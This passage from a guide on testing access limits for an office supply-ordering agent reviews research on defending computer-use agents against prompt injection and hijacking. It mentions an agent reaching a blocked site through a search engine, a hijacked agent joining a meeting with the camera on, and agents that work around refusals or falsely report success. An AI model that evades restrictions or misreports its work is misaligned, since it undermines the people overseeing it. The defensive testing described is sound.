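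Strict rules can prevent a lot of legitimate work. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) tests a system called CSAgent, which reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 47.18% to 1.97%. The share of real tasks that agents completed while under attack also fell, from 53.75% to 35.48%. CSAgent blocked some actions that depended on information from websites and email, and the tests ended each task at the first refusal, even though a user could have approved some of those actions.

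Some defences are less disruptive. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) stopped every attack in its tests. During ordinary work, it reviewed 0.89% of the agent's tool calls and blocked 0.11%, though a single blocked call can ruin a task.

Limiting access also doesn't help when the data is false. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a set of controls that included least privilege made no difference to attacks that used data fields to manipulate a diagnosis in a medical workflow, though it reduced other attacks. For the supplies agent, the equivalent would be a wrong product code in the order list.

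### Experiments on screen-operating agents

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension for controlling what an agent can do on a website. Because a click doesn't reveal its purpose, the extension checks the requests the browser sends to the site, which have recognisable meanings such as "add an SSH key". To test it, they wrote 12 scripts that did what a completely hijacked agent might do on GitLab, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. All 12 scripts failed when they had permission only to read and write issues.

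This is strong evidence for those 12 actions on that site, because the test didn't depend on whether a model was tricked. The test doesn't show how many ordinary tasks an agent could still complete across the web. A hijacked agent could still write any text in a GitLab comment.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that limits what the agent sees by covering the parts of the screen that a stranger could have written. A second model reads the covered text, and the main model can act on something from it only after a check against a trusted source. The system in *Prismata* (2026) also restricts what a web agent sees on each page. CSAgent, which was also tested on phone apps, works out which function a tap would trigger and checks whether the user's request allows it.

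| System | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate | 0 of 12 scripts | No broad test |
| SA-CUA | 46.2% before, 0% after | 58.3% before, 30.6% after on desktop tasks; 90.9% before, 50.5% after on web tasks |
| Prismata | 85.5% before, 0.7% after | 29.9% before, 26.6% after |
| CSAgent on phones | 1.21% of simulated wrong actions | A drop of less than 5% |

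The rows aren't comparable, because the attacks, tasks and models differ. The SA-CUA figures are for Qwen3.8-27B, and for the 46.2% figure, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. SA-CUA lost so many ordinary tasks partly because some depend on text that nobody can verify. For example, an agent looking for a used laptop in good condition may have only the seller's description to rely on.

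CSAgent's first set of rules had gaps on the phone tasks, but one round of corrections closed every gap the tests had found. That is a good reason to test a setup, fix it and test it again.

### What tighter limits cost

The best measurements of how ordinary office restrictions affect agents come from tests of agents that write code and run commands. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under stricter rules. The strictest setup allowed connections only to listed sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

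Removing administrator rights alone had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the tasks with full control, 56.6% as an ordinary user and 53.9% under the strictest rules. The drop would probably be much smaller for an agent that orders toner, since it doesn't need to install software or change system settings.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strictest rules. Most of the additional failures were runs that used up their time or finished with a wrong answer rather than stopping early. A test of a restricted agent should therefore include a step that the rules forbid, to see what the agent does. An agent that says it can't continue is much easier to supervise than one that spends an hour looking for another way or falsely reports success.

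Before every run, Davidovich and colleagues used small probes to confirm that each restriction was working, and they didn't start the run if any of them wasn't. The office manager can do much the same by hand.

### A test procedure

The tests should start before the agent has any way to pay, so that a mistake in an early test can't cost much.

1. List what the agent must be able to do and what it must not be able to do.
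2. Sign in as the agent, in its own browser, and try everything on both lists by hand.
3. Run the task with dummy data and stop before the final step.
4. Put a harmless instruction in a page you control and have the agent read that page.
5. Compare the agent's report with its log and with the site's own records.
6. End the agent's access and try to get back in.

The second step needs both lists because forbidden sites can fail to load for reasons other than the allow list. If the network is down, for example, none of them will load, and the allow list will seem to work perfectly. Successfully opening the shop immediately afterwards rules this out.

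A tester should also try more than one route to anything forbidden. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. For a blocked site, the tester should type the address, follow a link to it and look for it through any search page the agent can use.

It is easy to miss permissions that seem unrelated to the task. Shapira and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent running in the user's own browser joins a video meeting with the camera and microphone on, using permission the user had already given the meeting site. The tester should check the browser's site permissions and remove any the task doesn't need.

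Dummy data should be easy to recognise. A made-up customer called "Zebra Test 41" is better than a copy of a real one because the tester can later search for that name in sent messages, uploaded files and web logs. If a shopping site has no test mode, the agent can fill a basket and stop before checkout.

For the fourth step, the manager could put the dummy order list on a page of the company's website and add an instruction for the agent to open a second page. The first page must be added to the allow list temporarily, while the second should stay off it. Before the test, the manager should open the second page from another computer to check that the page's log records visits. Planting the instruction in a review on the shop's site would be a bad idea, because other people's agents might read it.

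The tester also has to confirm that the agent saw the instruction, because a run in which the agent never opens the page doesn't show how it would respond. In a small additional experiment by Hagverdiyev, the agent reached the planted text in only 15 of 24 attacked runs with broad access and 17 of 24 with limited access. Even if the agent reads the instruction and ignores it, the test hasn't checked the allow list, because the agent never tried to open the second page. The manager has to try opening that page by hand.

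The site's records matter most in the fifth step. The agent's log might show one click on "Place order" while the shop's order history shows two orders, perhaps because the page reloaded. The manager should use their own browser to check the order history, the card's charges and the account's security page.

The procedure for closing sessions and tokens already includes the checks needed for the sixth step. Running it once before the first real order, while there is still nothing to steal, shows whether the shop's "sign out everywhere" button works.

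### How little a clean run proves

Suppose an agent has an unknown chance *p* of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

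When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but an agent that fails 1 time in 20 would have about a 5% chance of completing all 60 runs without a failure.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
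| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few runs and would give 30%. At 12 orders a year, the office would need five years to collect 60 runs. If the failure rate were 5%, the chance of at least one bad order in a given year would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

Published tests can be just as small. Seip and colleagues tried 10 of their harder attacks on Claude Opus 5, and none succeeded. If those attacks were a random sample of the ones the model will face, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by emailing a sales report to someone whose address resembled a colleague's.

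The tester should vary the products, the wording of the request and the state of the basket, and include an out-of-stock item. Repeating the same order 60 times in an afternoon doesn't amount to 60 independent tests, because the agent will tend to behave the same way when the page and the request are the same.

The formula assumes that each run is a draw from the same pool. This assumption fails when attackers adapt, because they choose what goes into the pool and can keep changing it until something works. If one planted sentence fails 60 times, that is very little evidence that a different sentence will fail, especially if its author has studied those 60 failures. *Conartist* (2026) tests this kind of attack, in which the planted text changes in response to the agent's behaviour.

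Tests of fixed rules are more reliable. If the network blocks the manager from connecting to an unlisted site, it will also block a hijacked agent using the same route. The test doesn't need 60 repetitions, but it has to cover every route, and its result no longer holds once someone changes the settings. An hour spent trying forbidden actions by hand is usually more useful than an hour spent watching the agent behave well.

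### One order from setup to closure

Suppose the office wants two toner cartridges and three boxes of paper. The total is $182 with tax and delivery, and the virtual card has a $200 cap. The agent has its own login at the shop, in a virtual machine with its own browser. The manager works through these checks in order:

| | Check | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the agent, try to add a user and change the delivery address | The shop refuses both | Pass |
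| 2 | Open the manager's usual mail site in the agent's browser | A login page appears | Pass |
| 3 | Open the shop, then the unlisted test page | Only the shop loads | Pass |
| 4 | With no card saved, fill a basket and go to the last page before ordering | The checkout offers no way to pay | Fail: it offers payment by invoice |
| 5 | Repeat checks 1 and 4 after the repair | The shop refuses both changes and offers no way to pay | Pass |
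| 6 | Have the agent fill a basket from the dummy list with the planted instruction | The basket matches the list, and the unlisted page's log shows no visit | Pass |
| 7 | Empty the basket, take the dummy list's page off the allow list and try to open it | The page doesn't load | Pass |
| 8 | Save the virtual card with a $5 cap and try to buy an $8 pack of pens | The card issuer declines the payment | Pass |
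| 9 | Raise the cap to $200, have the agent fill the real basket, and read the checkout page before approving | The right goods, the Leeds address and a total of $182 | Pass |
| 10 | Compare the shop's order history with the card's charges | One order and one charge, both for $182 | Pass |
| 11 | Sign out of every session from another browser, then reload the agent's | A login page appears | Pass |
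| 12 | Delete the virtual machine and suspend the agent's login, then try that login elsewhere | The shop refuses it | Pass |
| 13 | When the goods arrive, close the card and look for it in the shop's payment settings | The issuer lists the card as closed, and the shop no longer has it | Pass |

The fourth check failed because the shop had automatically given the agent's login the company's invoice terms, with a credit limit of $5,000. The $200 cap on the card wouldn't have limited purchases made on invoice. An ordinary test order wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the agent would have used the card.

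The manager asks the shop to remove invoice payment from the agent's login, and the shop confirms the change by email the next day. The manager goes through the checkout again rather than relying on the email. They also repeat the first check, because the staff edited the login's role to make the change and could have altered something else.

The eighth check uses a $5 cap because testing the real $200 cap would mean trying to spend more than $200. If the $5 cap fails, the office will only have bought a pack of pens. A card that declines every charge would also pass this check, but the real order in the tenth check shows that the card can make purchases.

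Passing the sixth check is the weakest evidence in the table, because it shows only that one model ignored one instruction on one day. The third and seventh checks are more reassuring because they show that an unlisted page won't load even if the agent follows such an instruction in future.

### Signs of drift and when to test again

A setup drifts when the agent's access no longer matches what someone tested. Each change is often reasonable by itself. For example, a colleague adds a site to the allow list to fix a broken page, or the manager raises the spending cap for one large order and forgets to lower it.

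| Sign | What may have happened | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout offers a new way to pay | The shop saved a card or restored invoice terms | Payment |
| The agent's browser is already signed in when a run starts | The last closing failed, or synchronisation is on | Sessions and saved passwords |
| The allow list is longer than the written record | Someone fixed a blocked page and left the entry | Sites |
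| The log shows no blocked requests for months | The log or the block has stopped working | One forbidden site |
| Runs suddenly take much longer | The site has changed, or the agent is working around a refusal | The dummy run |
| The manager approves orders within seconds | Nobody is reading them | The approval step, with a deliberate mistake in the basket |

To test the last of these, a colleague can add an extra item to a test basket and see whether the manager notices. The shop should be unable to charge for the basket at that point.

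Even if nothing looks wrong, the office should test the setup again after changes such as a new model, a major browser update, a redesigned checkout, a different role for the agent or a new person approving its orders. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that attacks, models and tool definitions change, and recommends reporting security results together with the model version and the permissions in use. The office's record should include both, along with the date and result of each check, so that staff can tell whether an earlier pass still applies.

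After a change, the manager needs to repeat only the checks it could affect. A new model can't alter the shop's permissions, so the manager can repeat the dummy run and the planted-instruction test and skip the role checks. A redesigned shop could affect almost all 13 checks, for example by changing which domains the checkout needs. Before each monthly order, the manager can do a five-minute version that covers the payment page, the mail site and one unlisted address. The full set is due again before March 31, 2027, when the agent's account expires and someone has to decide whether to renew it.
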